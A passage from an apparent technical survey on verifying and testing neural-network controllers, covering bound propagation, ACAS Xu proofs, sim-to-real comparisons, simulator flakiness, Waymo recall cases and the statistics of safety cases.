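The braking car's margin is m = 5 − e − 20t. If the sensor error e is at most 2.5 m and the brake delay t is at most 0.125 s, the margin is at least 5 − 2.5 − 2.5 = 0, so the car stops in time. This one-line proof covers infinitely many inputs, while a million passing runs could still miss a small failure region between the tested points.

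The proof does not cover inputs outside the set. One of the two errors exceeds its limit in about 1.2% of runs, so the tester can conclude only that the failure probability is at most 1.2%, about sixty times the true value. Proofs for more boxes of inputs would lower this bound.

### Pushing an interval through a network

The weights of a neural network also define a formula, though a very long one. Many networks consist of weighted sums and rectified linear units (ReLUs), which return their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Bound propagation computes, layer by layer, a range guaranteed to contain each unit's output.

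Take a network with one input x, two ReLUs and one output y:

- h₁ = max(0, x + 1)
- h₂ = max(0, x)
- y = h₁ − h₂

Suppose x lies between −1 and 1, and the output is safe if y is at most 1.5. Then h₁ lies between 0 and 2, and h₂ lies between 0 and 1, so y = h₁ − h₂ lies between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2. This range is correct but too wide to prove that y is at most 1.5, because h₁ reaches 2 only when x = 1, and h₂ is then 1, not 0.

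One remedy is to split the input range and bound each piece separately:

| Range of x | Range of h₁ | Range of h₂ | Range of y |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 1 to 1.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 1.5 to 2 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1.5 |

No piece allows y to exceed 1.5, so the proof is complete.

CROWN, a widely used algorithm, instead bounds each unit by straight lines in x, which preserves the fact that h₁ and h₂ depend on the same x. The unit h₁ is exactly x + 1, while h₂ is never below the line x or above the line (x + 1)/2. Therefore y is at most (x + 1) − x = 1 and at least (x + 1) − (x + 1)/2 = (x + 1)/2, which is never negative. These bounds give a range of 0 to 1, which is the exact range of y. In larger networks the lines fit less closely and the gaps accumulate from layer to layer. The computed range can then be wider than the true one, but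 never narrower, so a failed proof does not show that the network is unsafe.

### Aircraft collision avoidance

An early application was a prototype of ACAS Xu, the unmanned-aircraft version of the ACAS X collision avoidance system. The prototype replaced a lookup table of more than 2 GB with 45 networks of 300 ReLUs each. Engineers had previously tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argued that these tests could not rule out faulty advice between the tested inputs.

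If the sign of every ReLU's input is known, the network becomes linear and easy to analyse. But 300 ReLUs have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of signs, and Katz and colleagues show that verifying such networks is NP-complete in general. Their algorithm, Reluplex, fixes a ReLU as positive or negative only when it cannot proceed otherwise. After it had fixed about 10% of the ReLUs, the tightened bounds often settled all the others. Earlier specialised tools could handle networks with only 10 to 20 hidden units.

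Reluplex proved that 42 of the networks never advise "clear of conflict" in a defined set of situations with an intruder directly ahead. It also found an input for which one network's advice was inconsistent with the lookup table, confirming a discrepancy already seen in simulations. The check of another property timed out. A further property was false for 35 networks, but the developers later judged the behaviour acceptable, so the property was wrong.

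Each of these results is about a single decision, but whether the aircraft collide depends on a long series of decisions and on how the aircraft move between them. Reachability analysis covers the whole loop by computing every state the system can reach from a set of starting states, or every state from which it can reach a collision.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, worked backward from collisions. They rounded the positions, speeds and headings to a grid before passing them to the network, which left a finite number of inputs. From each set of collision states, they computed where the aircraft could have been a second earlier and kept the states in which the network would have given the command needed to reach the collision. They repeated this until no earlier states remained or they reached a valid starting state.

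They assumed perfect sensors, instant turns and an intruder that flies straight. Even so, they usually found a real collision within a minute. In one collision, the aircraft was already moving out of the intruder's path when the system turned it back into it.

For comparison, Bak and Tran ran a hundred batches of 1.5 million random simulations each. A batch averaged 17 collisions when both aircraft were at the same height, and 0.07, or about one in 21 million runs, when the height difference was shrinking. They drew the starting conditions uniformly from the whole operating range, so these rates are not the probabilities of a collision in use.

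They proved that the system is safe when its own aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof took 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million cases. It applies only to the version with rounded inputs, so the original networks could still fail.

### Steering between the test conditions

Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, applied bound propagation to networks that steer a simulated car from camera images. For each of two roads, a highway and an urban arterial with tighter corners, they trained one network on clear conditions alone and another on clear conditions, fog, night and low sun. The four networks have between 5,152 and 101,888 ReLUs and control only the steering. The car drives at a constant 20 mph.

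At points along the road, Ghalan and colleagues rendered a clear image and a degraded image from the same camera position. They defined the strengths in between as blends:

image(s) = clear + s × (degraded − clear), with s from 0 to 1.

The verifier then has one unknown number at each point instead of thousands of pixels. CROWN computed bounds on the steering for 16 sub-intervals of s at each point.

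The tolerance comes from the width of the lane. The lane is 3.5 m wide and the car 2.164 m, which leaves 0.668 m on each side. At speed v, a constant steering error Δδ moves the car sideways by

v²T²Δδ / (2L)

after T seconds, where L is the distance between the axles, 3.005 m. With v = 8.94 m/s and T = 1.85 s, the car reaches the edge of the lane if the error is about 0.84°. This is 0.0120 of the maximum steering angle of 70°.

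Ghalan and colleagues averaged the change in steering, relative to the clear image, over all points on the road. They certified a network for a condition if this average stayed within the tolerance for every choice of strengths, including those that differ from point to point. They also drove three laps under each condition at full strength.

On the highway, all six of the verifier's verdicts for degraded conditions matched the results of the laps. On the arterial, the network trained only on clear conditions left the lane in fog, at night and in low sun, and the verifier did not certify it for any of the three. The table shows four of the arterial results, with bias as a multiple of the tolerance.

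| Training and condition | Laps at full strength | Bias at full strength | Largest bias reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear only, fog | Left the lane | 0.69 | 1.01, with s = 0.41 everywhere |
| Clear only, low sun | Left the lane | 0.37 | 1.87, with s = 0.60 everywhere |
| All four, fog | Stayed in the lane | Below 1 | 1.179, with s varying along the road |
| All four, night | Stayed in the lane | Below 1 | 1.210, with s varying along the road |

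In the first two rows, both conditions would have passed a check done only at full strength, because the bias was largest at an intermediate strength. In severity sweeps on robots, some perturbations also did more harm at a mild setting than at a strong one.

In the last two rows the network passed every lap, but the verifier still could not certify it. Each lap has the same strength of fog or darkness everywhere, and no single strength tried by Ghalan and colleagues pushed the bias past the tolerance. The two results are consistent because the certificate would also have to cover strengths that change from one point to the next. Ghalan and colleagues found specific sequences of changing strengths for which the network's own steering exceeds the tolerance, so loose bounds did not cause the failures to certify. Whether these sequences matter in practice depends on whether similar conditions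 occur on the road. Fog can be patchy, but in these sequences the strength at every point is chosen to push the steering in the same direction.

The explanation for the failed laps is less convincing. Ghalan and colleagues attribute them to the larger bias at intermediate strengths, but they never drove the car at those strengths. The failed laps were at full strength, where the bias was only 0.69 and 0.37, so they show that a car can leave its lane even when the average bias is within the tolerance.

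Averaging is one possible reason. The arterial has 133 points about 1.6 seconds apart. A deviation of five times the tolerance at two neighbouring points could take the car out of its lane, but it would add only 10/133, or about 0.08, to the average. The bound on the average is proved, but the inference that the car stays in its lane rests on a comparison with a few laps.

That step also depends on the value of T, which Ghalan and colleagues fitted to the highway laps and reused on the arterial. The highway verdicts hold over a wide range of values, but the fog result of 1.01 would be within the tolerance if T were 1.83 s instead of 1.85 s. The low-sun result of 1.87 would remain outside it for any T above about 1.35 s. The tolerance also depends on the speed, and at 40 mph the same formula would give a quarter of the tolerance.

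The blends are another weak point. Real fog hides distant objects more than near ones, so a half-strength blend may differ from an image of thinner fog. Ghalan and colleagues rejected a realistic-looking mathematical fog model because it affected the steering far more than the simulator's fog did. Checking the blends the same way would require rendering fog at intermediate densities. All of this evidence also comes from one simulator.

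A tester could find the worst combination of perturbations by trying ten strengths at each of 133 points, 1,330 images in all, and keeping the worst strength at each point. This works because the average is a sum in which each point contributes separately, so the tester need not drive all 10¹³³ combinations, which would be far too many. The proof adds coverage of the strengths between those ten.

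### Proving the controller instead of the planner

Many planners are too large for this kind of analysis over a whole run. Nath, Yin and Chou (2025), in *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners*, studied models that generate a complete path, including diffusion models and a vision-language model. Such planners often have millions of parameters. Nath and colleagues therefore fixed one generated path at a time and verified a small network, with at most 100 neurons, that steers the robot along it:

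1. Generate a path and discard it if it hits an obstacle or misses the goal.
2. Define a box of starting states and limits on the disturbance at each time step.
3. Use bound propagation through the controller and the robot's equations of motion to compute a box that contains every state the robot can reach at each step.
4. If every box avoids the obstacles and the last one lies inside the goal, add the path to a library.
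5. In use, ask the planner for a path, but follow the most similar one in the library.

The large planner remains unverified, but it can now only influence which verified path the robot follows. For a simulated drone moving in a vertical plane, 78.5% of a diffusion model's paths were safe when the drone executed them directly, and 94.4% were safe with the small controller. The proof for the verified path covered every starting point in the chosen box.

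In another test with this type of drone, a million random simulations of one path produced seven collisions, which prove that the path is unsafe. The computed boxes also overlapped the obstacle, but this shows only that the proof failed, since the boxes may include states the drone can never reach. Nath and colleagues nevertheless conclude that their method finds the danger immediately, whereas sampling is inefficient. Simulation would have taken about 140,000 runs on average to find the first collision.

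The proofs hold only for small sets of starting states. In the main tests with the planar drone, the starting position could vary by 15 cm in each direction, with no uncertainty in tilt or speed. The proofs also depend on correct equations of motion and obstacle positions. For a drone with 12 state variables, verifying one path took 36 minutes.

### Combining search and proof

Verification tools combine bound propagation with a search for violations:

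1. Compute bounds for the whole input set. If they satisfy the constraint, the proof is complete.
2. Otherwise, look for an input that violates it, and stop if one turns up.
3. If none does, split the set and repeat the process for each part.

In the small network above, suppose the limit on y is 0.9 instead of 1.5. The bound of 1 is then too high to prove that y stays within the limit, but running the network at x = 0.5 gives y = 1, which is a counterexample. Bak and Tran's method also alternates between proof and testing. It replays each collision from the rounded system on the original networks, and if the aircraft miss each other, it makes the grid finer.

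Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the winning tool combined CROWN-style bounds with repeated splitting. The competition awarded ten points for a proof or a counterexample and deducted 150 for a wrong answer. Rounding can cause wrong answers, because many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic while networks run with limited precision. The organisers therefore rerun each counterexample on the network, although a result very close to the limit can still depend on the software that runs it.

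In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) combined a search for failures with proof for a car that brakes for a stationary obstacle. One network estimates the distance from a camera image, and another chooses how hard to brake. A third network replaces the camera by generating an image for each state of the car, with some variation in appearance. They divided the starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. For each cell, they first simulated many runs with random starts and images, and attempted a proof only if none failed.

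Using greyscale images, the analysis found failures in 3,464 cells and proved the other 6,536 safe. An earlier method had left 3,868 cells undecided, and all but one turned out to be safe, so nearly every failed proof was due to loose bounds rather than a fault in the car. Random simulation found most of the failures and took the least computation of any step. The whole analysis took 1,043 GPU-hours, about 1,030 of them on the cells that the earlier method could not decide.

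The resulting map resembles the one from Part-X, but its safe labels rest on proof instead of statistical confidence. Akinwande and colleagues mark a whole cell as failing if a single run in it fails, so the 35% of cells marked as failing is not a failure probability. The proofs also cover only images that the third network can generate, and there is no guarantee that those images match what a real camera would produce.

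### What each proof requires

The studies differ in what they analyse and in the conditions their proofs cover.

| Study | Networks analysed | Conditions covered | Whole run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Katz and colleagues | 45 networks of 300 ReLUs | Ranges of position, heading and speed | No, one decision |
| Bak and Tran | The same type of network | Straight-flying intruder, perfect sensors | Yes, with rounded inputs |
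| Ghalan and colleagues | 5,152 to 101,888 ReLUs | Blends of two images at each point | No, average steering bias |
| Nath and colleagues | At most 100 neurons | Small box of starts, limited disturbances | Yes, along one fixed path |
| Akinwande and colleagues | Distance estimator and braking controller | All starting cells, all generated images | Yes, with generated images |

Random testing and most search methods need only the planner's outputs, so an outside assessor can use them without the developer's weights. Bound propagation requires the weights and the architecture. Bak and Tran's method doesn't, because it only runs the network, but it has to enumerate every rounded input, which is feasible for a network with few inputs and not for one that takes camera images.

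The size of network that formal proof can handle depends on what the proof must cover. The 2026 competition included an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but each problem covered only one execution of the network. Nath and colleagues put the limit at a few hundred neurons for proofs over a whole run, because the bounds loosen at every step. When they analysed a planner with about 750 neurons directly, the computed boxes grew without limit even though the simulated paths stayed close together. Ghalan and colleagues could handle more than 100,000 ReLUs because they considered one image at a time and varied only one number.

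The need for a proof can also push engineers towards a less accurate network. With colour images, Akinwande and colleagues verified 120 cells in about 10 GPU-hours using a small convolutional distance estimator, but only 10 cells using a larger, attention-based one. The larger network's distance errors were less than half as big.

The shape of the input set matters most when there are many perturbations. In the earlier example with 200 noise values, the planner fails when their average exceeds 0.25, which happens in about 2 runs in 10,000. If the tester limits each value separately, she can prove safety only for limits up to 0.25, because all 200 values could reach the limit together. The chance that every value in a run falls within that limit is about 1 in 10¹⁴¹, so the proof would cover almost no real runs. A set that limits the average instead would cover 99.98% of them, but the tester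 would first have to know that failure depends on the average.

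## Comparing simulated failures with physical tests and field records

The proofs in the previous section hold for a mathematical model of the vehicle, and the searches and probability estimates before them hold for a simulator. Before relying on either, an engineer needs to know how many simulated failures also happen in the real world, and how many real failures the simulator would have produced.

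### A pedestrian on a test track

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) replayed simulated tests with a real car. The car ran Apollo 3.5, an open-source driving system that uses neural networks for perception. It turned right at an intersection while a pedestrian started to cross, hesitated and then walked on. They varied when the pedestrian set off, how far she walked before hesitating, and how long she hesitated. The safety constraint required the centres of the car and the pedestrian to stay more than 2.5 m apart.

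Researchers built a digital copy of a California test track and simulated 1,294 random cases, 2% of which broke a safety constraint. They chose seven cases to replay on the track with a pedestrian dummy on a motorised platform. Setting up took eight people half a day, and each run took 10 to 15 minutes.

| Result in simulation | Cases | Track runs | Track runs that broke the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
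| Failed | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Passed, close to failing cases | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Passed, surrounded by passing cases | 2 | 5 | 0 |

On the track, 62.5% of the runs that repeated a simulated failure also failed, including one collision, and 93.3% of the runs that repeated a simulated pass also passed. If the runs were independent, a difference in failure rates this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, so the simulator had some predictive value. The percentages are rough, with 95% confidence intervals of about 24% to 91% and 68% to 99.8%, respectively.

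The 93.3% figure is also less reassuring than it looks, because 98% of the simulated cases passed. If 1% of those passing cases would fail on the track, they would account for 44% of all track failures. Five runs far from any known failure are too few to detect a 1% failure rate.

Individual results varied widely. One passing case had a minimum distance of 5.85 m in simulation, but 1.94 m, 5.73 m and 6.36 m in its three track runs. Fremont and colleagues list several possible causes:

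- GPS error in the car's starting position,
- a person starting the dummy by hand when a timer ran out,
- incomplete physics in the simulator,
- differences between simulated and real sensor data,
- different timing, because Apollo ran on different computers.

They simulated four track runs again, five times each, using the pedestrian's actual timing, to separate errors in the set-up from errors in the simulator. They compared the car's paths with the Skorokhod metric, which measures the largest deviation between two paths, counting 1 m or 1 s as 1. The real and simulated paths differed by 5 to 11 on average, and the five simulations differed from one another by 1.1 to 3.7. The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator did not model a slight uphill slope accurately.

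A tester could transfer a guarantee from the simulator to the road if the deviation were small enough. The safest of the seven cases had a simulated margin of 3.45 m, which a deviation of 5 m could erase.

The track logs also contained evidence of what probably caused the six unsafe runs. In the collision, Apollo had failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. In four other runs the planner kept switching between yielding and overtaking, and in the remaining run it wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. This analysis covers only the track runs, so the simulated car may have failed in the same cases for different reasons.

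### Errors in the physics

The braking car example shows why a tester should replay passes as well as failures. The simulated car brakes at 8 m/s². The table shows the results if the real car brakes slightly less or more sharply, with the same sensor errors and brake delays as before.

| Real braking | Real failure probability | Simulated failures that also happen in reality | Real failures that also happen in simulation |
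|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 m/s² | 92 in 10,000 | 100% | 2% |
| 8 m/s² | 2 in 10,000 | 100% | 100% |
| 8.5 m/s² | 0.02 in 10,000 | 1% | 100% |

If the real brakes are 6% weaker than the simulator assumes, every simulated failure recurs on the track. A tester who replayed only those failures would conclude that the simulator was accurate, even though it had missed 98% of the real failures. The missed failures all had simulated margins below 1.67 m, so replaying near misses would have revealed some of them.

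Replaying tests on a track is slow, and many simulation studies leave it out, including the one on the commercial truck planner.

### Robot policies in simulation and reality

Recent robot studies usually compare the average success rates of several policies in simulation and on real robots. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) compared its simulated results with 752 real attempts to pick up objects and found a correlation of 0.96. It had fewer real attempts for opening and closing tasks, and those estimates were less certain. *RoboWorld* (2026) replaced the physical environment with a neural network that generates what the robot would see, and found a correlation of 0.989 across eight policies. *WorldComposer* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91 for four policies on three tasks.

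Some of the other comparisons are very small. *DREAM* (2026) found correlations of 0.98 and 0.99 on two tasks, but with only three policies. With three policies, two unrelated sets of normally distributed scores would have a correlation of at least 0.98 about 6% of the time. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) also used three policies and compared simulated and real results on only one task. *PolaRiS* (2025) used six environments, with 20 real runs per policy in each, so a success rate near 50% in one environment has a standard error of about 11 percentage points.

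A correlation can also be unstable when the policies have similar success rates, according to *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026). The paper describes an alternative that penalises a simulator for ranking two policies in the wrong order. The penalty grows with the difference in their real performance.

A simulator can rank policies correctly and still get their failure rates wrong. In *DREAM*, simulated success was 7 to 14 points lower than real success in all but one comparison, while *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) found slightly higher scores in simulation. Neither error matters much when choosing between policies, but a 7-point error is too large for estimating rare failures, since it is 350 times the braking car's failure probability.

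Average success rates also do not show whether the same inputs fail in simulation and in reality. Suppose a robot fails from 20% of starting positions in simulation and from 20% in reality. The rates match, but if the two sets of positions are unrelated, only a fifth of the simulated failures would recur on the real robot.

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) warns that real and simulated results can correlate weakly when both runs start from the same position. It therefore simulates 20 starting positions within a 2 cm square around the real one and averages the results. Averaging makes the predicted success rate more stable but could hide a failure region smaller than the square.

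### Repeated runs that differ

Some simulators return different results for the same test. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) found significant variation between runs with identical starting conditions in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. According to *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026), a later study by Osikowicz and colleagues found that a third of the driving scenarios run in CARLA were potentially flaky, meaning they might pass in some runs and fail in others.

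In experiments with a tool for selecting driving tests, *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) found that 1% to 5% of tests were flaky (passing on some runs and failing on others), depending on how failure was defined. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists physics calculations, image rendering and concurrency (parts of the software running at the same time) as possible causes of flakiness.

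Even a small error rate matters when real failures are rare. If each safe run of the braking car had a 1% chance of ending in a spurious collision, about 98% of the collisions a tester saw would be spurious. If these errors were independent, rerunning each collision twice and keeping only those that recurred both times would reduce the spurious share to about 0.5%.

However, an inconsistent failure still matters if the variation comes from the planner. Fremont and colleagues used a deterministic simulator, so they attributed the differences between repeated simulations to Apollo or its connection to the simulator. One of their failing cases broke the constraint in two of four track runs. A car that comes too close to a pedestrian in half of its attempts is unsafe, so testers should record how often each failure recurs instead of deleting it.

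Testers can also run the same scenario in a second simulator. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) treats a result as more reliable if two simulators agree. It also warns that a search in only one simulator may end up refining flaky tests. Agreement is weaker evidence if both simulators share a simplification, such as perfect brakes or drivers who never react.

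### Traffic that does not react and unrealistic sensor noise

Many simulators replay recorded traffic, which can create collisions that would not happen on the road. Suppose the tested car is travelling at 20 m/s and brakes at 4 m/s², with another car 25 m behind. If the other car repeats its recorded movement at a constant 20 m/s, it hits the tested car after about 3.5 seconds. A real driver who reacted after one second and braked equally hard would stop 5 m behind the tested car.

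Replayed traffic can also hide failures. The recorded drivers were reacting to a human driver in the planner's place, and may have slowed down to let that person merge. If the planner merges too aggressively at the same moment, the replayed cars still slow down.

A noise model can also leave out the errors that matter most. If the braking car's real sensor also missed the obstacle entirely in one run in 1,000, the failure probability would rise from about 2 in 10,000 to about 12 in 10,000. A search limited to normal errors of a few metres would find none of these extra failures. The way a tester applies noise also affects the results, as Lambertenghi and colleagues found when they went from recorded data to a moving car.

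### Waymo and stopped school buses

Waymo, an Alphabet company, operates driverless taxis in several US cities. In autumn 2025, its cars repeatedly passed school buses that had stopped to load or unload children. Waymo explains the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator.

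Waymo's software already had a feature that kept its cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. Afterwards, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way and drove on. According to Waymo, the feature had not caused this behaviour before the release, so the failure came from an interaction between two parts of the software.

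Waymo found the problem through events on the road, and its engineers identified the cause in October while investigating a rise in the number of these events. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that the agency had opened its own investigation after a media report about a car in Atlanta. The recall report does not describe the tests that the August release had passed.

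Waymo counted 12 related citations between 25 September and 14 November. NHTSA estimated that the fleet drove about two million miles a week, which works out to one citation per 1.2 million miles. Citations undercount violations, since *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an NHTSA email to Waymo, mentions 19 documented incidents in Austin alone.

The failure was much more common when measured per school-bus encounter. In a statement in CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, Waymo's chief safety officer said that its cars encounter school buses thousands of times a week. If that means 3,000 a week, and the number was similar in autumn, Waymo received about one citation per 1,800 encounters. General driving would have been a very inefficient way to find the violation, but at that rate a tester who simulated 2,000 random school-bus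 encounters would have had about a two-in-three chance of seeing it, provided that the simulated buses triggered the same prediction error.

Waymo deployed a software fix to all affected cars by 17 November, after what the recall report calls "successful validation". But a year later NHTSA opened a new inquiry into the fix because most of the incidents it had identified happened after that date (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026).

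The fix therefore did not stop the violations, though it may have reduced them. The first known incident happened only eight weeks before the fix was complete. If 40% of the incidents happened in those eight weeks and 60% in 25 later school weeks, the weekly number would have fallen by about half. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that the total count is not public, and that Waymo says it has had no citations since March 2026.

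At least one later incident had a different immediate cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and asked a remote assistant whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus. This account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board, which has not yet determined the probable cause. A simulation in which remote assistants always answer correctly cannot produce this failure.

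Blad (2026) reports in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that Atlanta schools recorded nine violations from May 2025 onwards. Any that occurred before the August release must have had another cause.

### Closed freeway lanes

In spring 2026 Waymo cars entered freeway construction zones 13 times, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In Phoenix, cars drove past ramp-closure signs and into the zones once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to help the cars recognise and respond to closures. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes.

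Waymo attributed the May entries to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. It updated the software and began resuming freeway driving on 25 June. The problem returned, and in November California barred the cars from its freeways. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo then stopped freeway driving across the US and announced another recall. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* says California cited three entries in Burlingame on separate occasions.

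Field failures may also be statistically dependent, because cars with the same software can make the same mistake at the same place. All 13 spring failures happened on three days, with 1, 5 and 7 failures per day. If they were independent, the estimated rate would have a relative standard error of 1/√13, or 28%. If each day's failures share one cause, the error is √(1² + 5² + 7²)/13, or 67%.

### What crash rates can show

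Waymo says its cars outperform comparable human benchmarks and have far fewer crashes that cause injuries, according to The Straits Times. Crash-rate studies test such claims by comparing a fleet's crashes per mile with those of human drivers on similar roads.

Suppose human drivers have one injury crash per million miles and a fleet has 20 in 100 million miles. The fleet's rate is 80% lower, with a 95% interval of about 69% to 88% if the human rate is known exactly. This would be strong evidence that the fleet has fewer injury crashes overall. But a failure region that caused one injury crash per 100 million miles would only raise the count from 20 to 21, a change too small to detect from the total.

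Rarer crashes make even the comparison with human drivers difficult. If human drivers have a certain kind of fatal crash once per 100 million miles, a fleet with the same rate has a 37% chance of driving 100 million miles without one. To show with 95% confidence that its rate is lower, the fleet would need to drive about 300 million miles without such a crash, which would take nearly three years at two million miles a week.

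The software changes many times in three years, and miles driven with one version are not direct evidence about the next. NHTSA notes that Waymo passed 100 million miles in July 2025. A month later, Waymo released the software it blames for the school-bus violations.

Crash counts also omit violations that don't end in a crash. Waymo reports no collisions from the school-bus violations in its recall report or the closed-lane events behind its November recall, so a study of collisions would have included none of them.

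Comparing a car with a human driver in a single event can also overlook how the human would have driven beforehand. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran into the road near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. In a statement quoted by Blad, Waymo said that the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph, while its model of an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. The model puts the human in the same situation, so it does not test whether a careful driver would already have slowed down near a school when children were arriving.

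### Tracing a field failure to its cause

A tester can investigate a field failure by simulating the recorded conditions with the same software version, much as Fremont and colleagues did with their track runs. If repeated simulations do not reproduce the failure, the likely causes are wrong physics, unrealistic sensor data or different timing. Correcting these errors changes the margins, so the tester has to rerun the earlier tests.

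If the simulator reproduces the failure, it is accurate enough for this event, and the tester should check what probability the disturbance model gave to the conditions. If the model allowed for them but made them too rare, the failures she has already found are still failures, and she can correct the estimated failure probability by recalculating the importance weights with a corrected model. This needs no new runs if the original ones covered the newly likely conditions well.

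Reweighting the simulated results does not help if the tests left out the relevant conditions. For the Austin incident in January, a tester would have to add wrong answers from remote assistants as a perturbation, estimate how often they occur, and run new simulations, including some that combine a wrong answer with poor visibility or an unusual bus.

The public record often has too little detail to identify which kind of error caused testing to miss a failure. Waymo attributes the first school-bus violations to a decision by the software, so weak brakes or noisy sensors are unlikely explanations. Waymo's tests may have lacked suitable school-bus encounters, or the simulated buses may have behaved too simply to trigger the prediction error.

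NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a clearer case from April 2026. An empty Waymo car on a flooded road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. A simulated flood on a fast road might have exposed this failure, but more realistic sensor noise probably would not have, because the car had detected the water. As an interim remedy, Waymo stopped operating at times and places with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. This made the failure less likely but did not change how the planner responds to water.

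## What test results can support in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Simulated test runs can supply some of that evidence. To get from "no collisions in 2,000 runs" to "this car is safe enough for the road", an engineer has to argue four things:

1. The runs limit the failure probability in the simulator, for inputs drawn from the disturbance model.
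2. The simulator and the disturbance model are close enough to real use for that limit to hold on the road.
3. The safety constraint covers the hazards that matter.
4. The planner in the car is the same as the planner in the test.

More runs help only with the first.

### What 2,000 clean runs show

Suppose the planner fails with probability p in each independent random run. The chance that all n runs pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

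(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

If n independent runs all pass, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure probability p is the solution of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n. With 2,000 clean runs it is 0.15%, or three failures in 2,000 runs. If one of the n runs fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the tester needs about 3,160 runs to bring it back to 0.15%.

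The bound means that a planner with a failure probability above 0.15% would pass all 2,000 runs less than 5% of the time. The probability that the planner's failure probability is below 0.15% also depends on what the tester had reason to believe before the test, so it is not necessarily 95%.

Koopman and Wagner (2016), in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, apply the same rule to New York's taxis, which had seven crashes with a death or serious injury in 2015, or one per 134 million miles. An automated fleet would have to drive 401 million miles without such a crash to show with 95% confidence that it is at least as safe. All 13,437 taxis would take about five months to drive that far. Koopman and Wagner call this distance optimistic because it is enough only if crashes are independent and the test is representative.

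The rule fails for runs chosen by a search. It multiplies (1 − p) by itself n times because every random run has the same chance of failing, regardless of the other runs. Suppose a planner fails on every wet road, one drive in ten is on a wet road, and a search starts on dry roads and never leaves them. With random runs, the chance of 2,000 passes would be 0.9²⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10⁹¹. This search produces 2,000 passes every time, so a tester who applied the rule would claim an upper limit of 0.15% on the failure rate when the true rate is 10%.

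A tester can still combine the two methods by setting aside some runs for random sampling and applying the rule only to those. If 200 of 2,000 runs are random and those 200 produce no violations, the bound is 1.5%.

### Failure rates too low to test

Aviation engineers often aim for no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the same rule, showing this by testing would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for a single aircraft. Butler and Finelli, and separately Littlewood and Strigini, argued in 1993 that testing alone cannot establish such low failure rates for software. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) traces the term "ultra-high reliability" to this work.

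Kalra and Paddock made the argument for cars in a RAND study. US drivers had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013, so a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show that it is as safe. Showing a 20% lower rate would take about five billion miles. Zhao and colleagues calculate that a fleet with that lower rate would have about 43 fatalities over that distance. If the test were so short that far fewer fatalities were expected, an assessor could not distinguish a 20% improvement from luck.

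Simulation partly removes this obstacle. Warner and colleagues needed 47 seconds per run for their truck planner. At that speed, three billion runs would take about five months on 10,000 processors. But the resulting bound of one failure in a billion runs applies only to the simulator. If the simulator does not reproduce a failure that occurs in one real encounter in 10,000, the extra runs cannot reveal it.

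### Counting evidence from before the test

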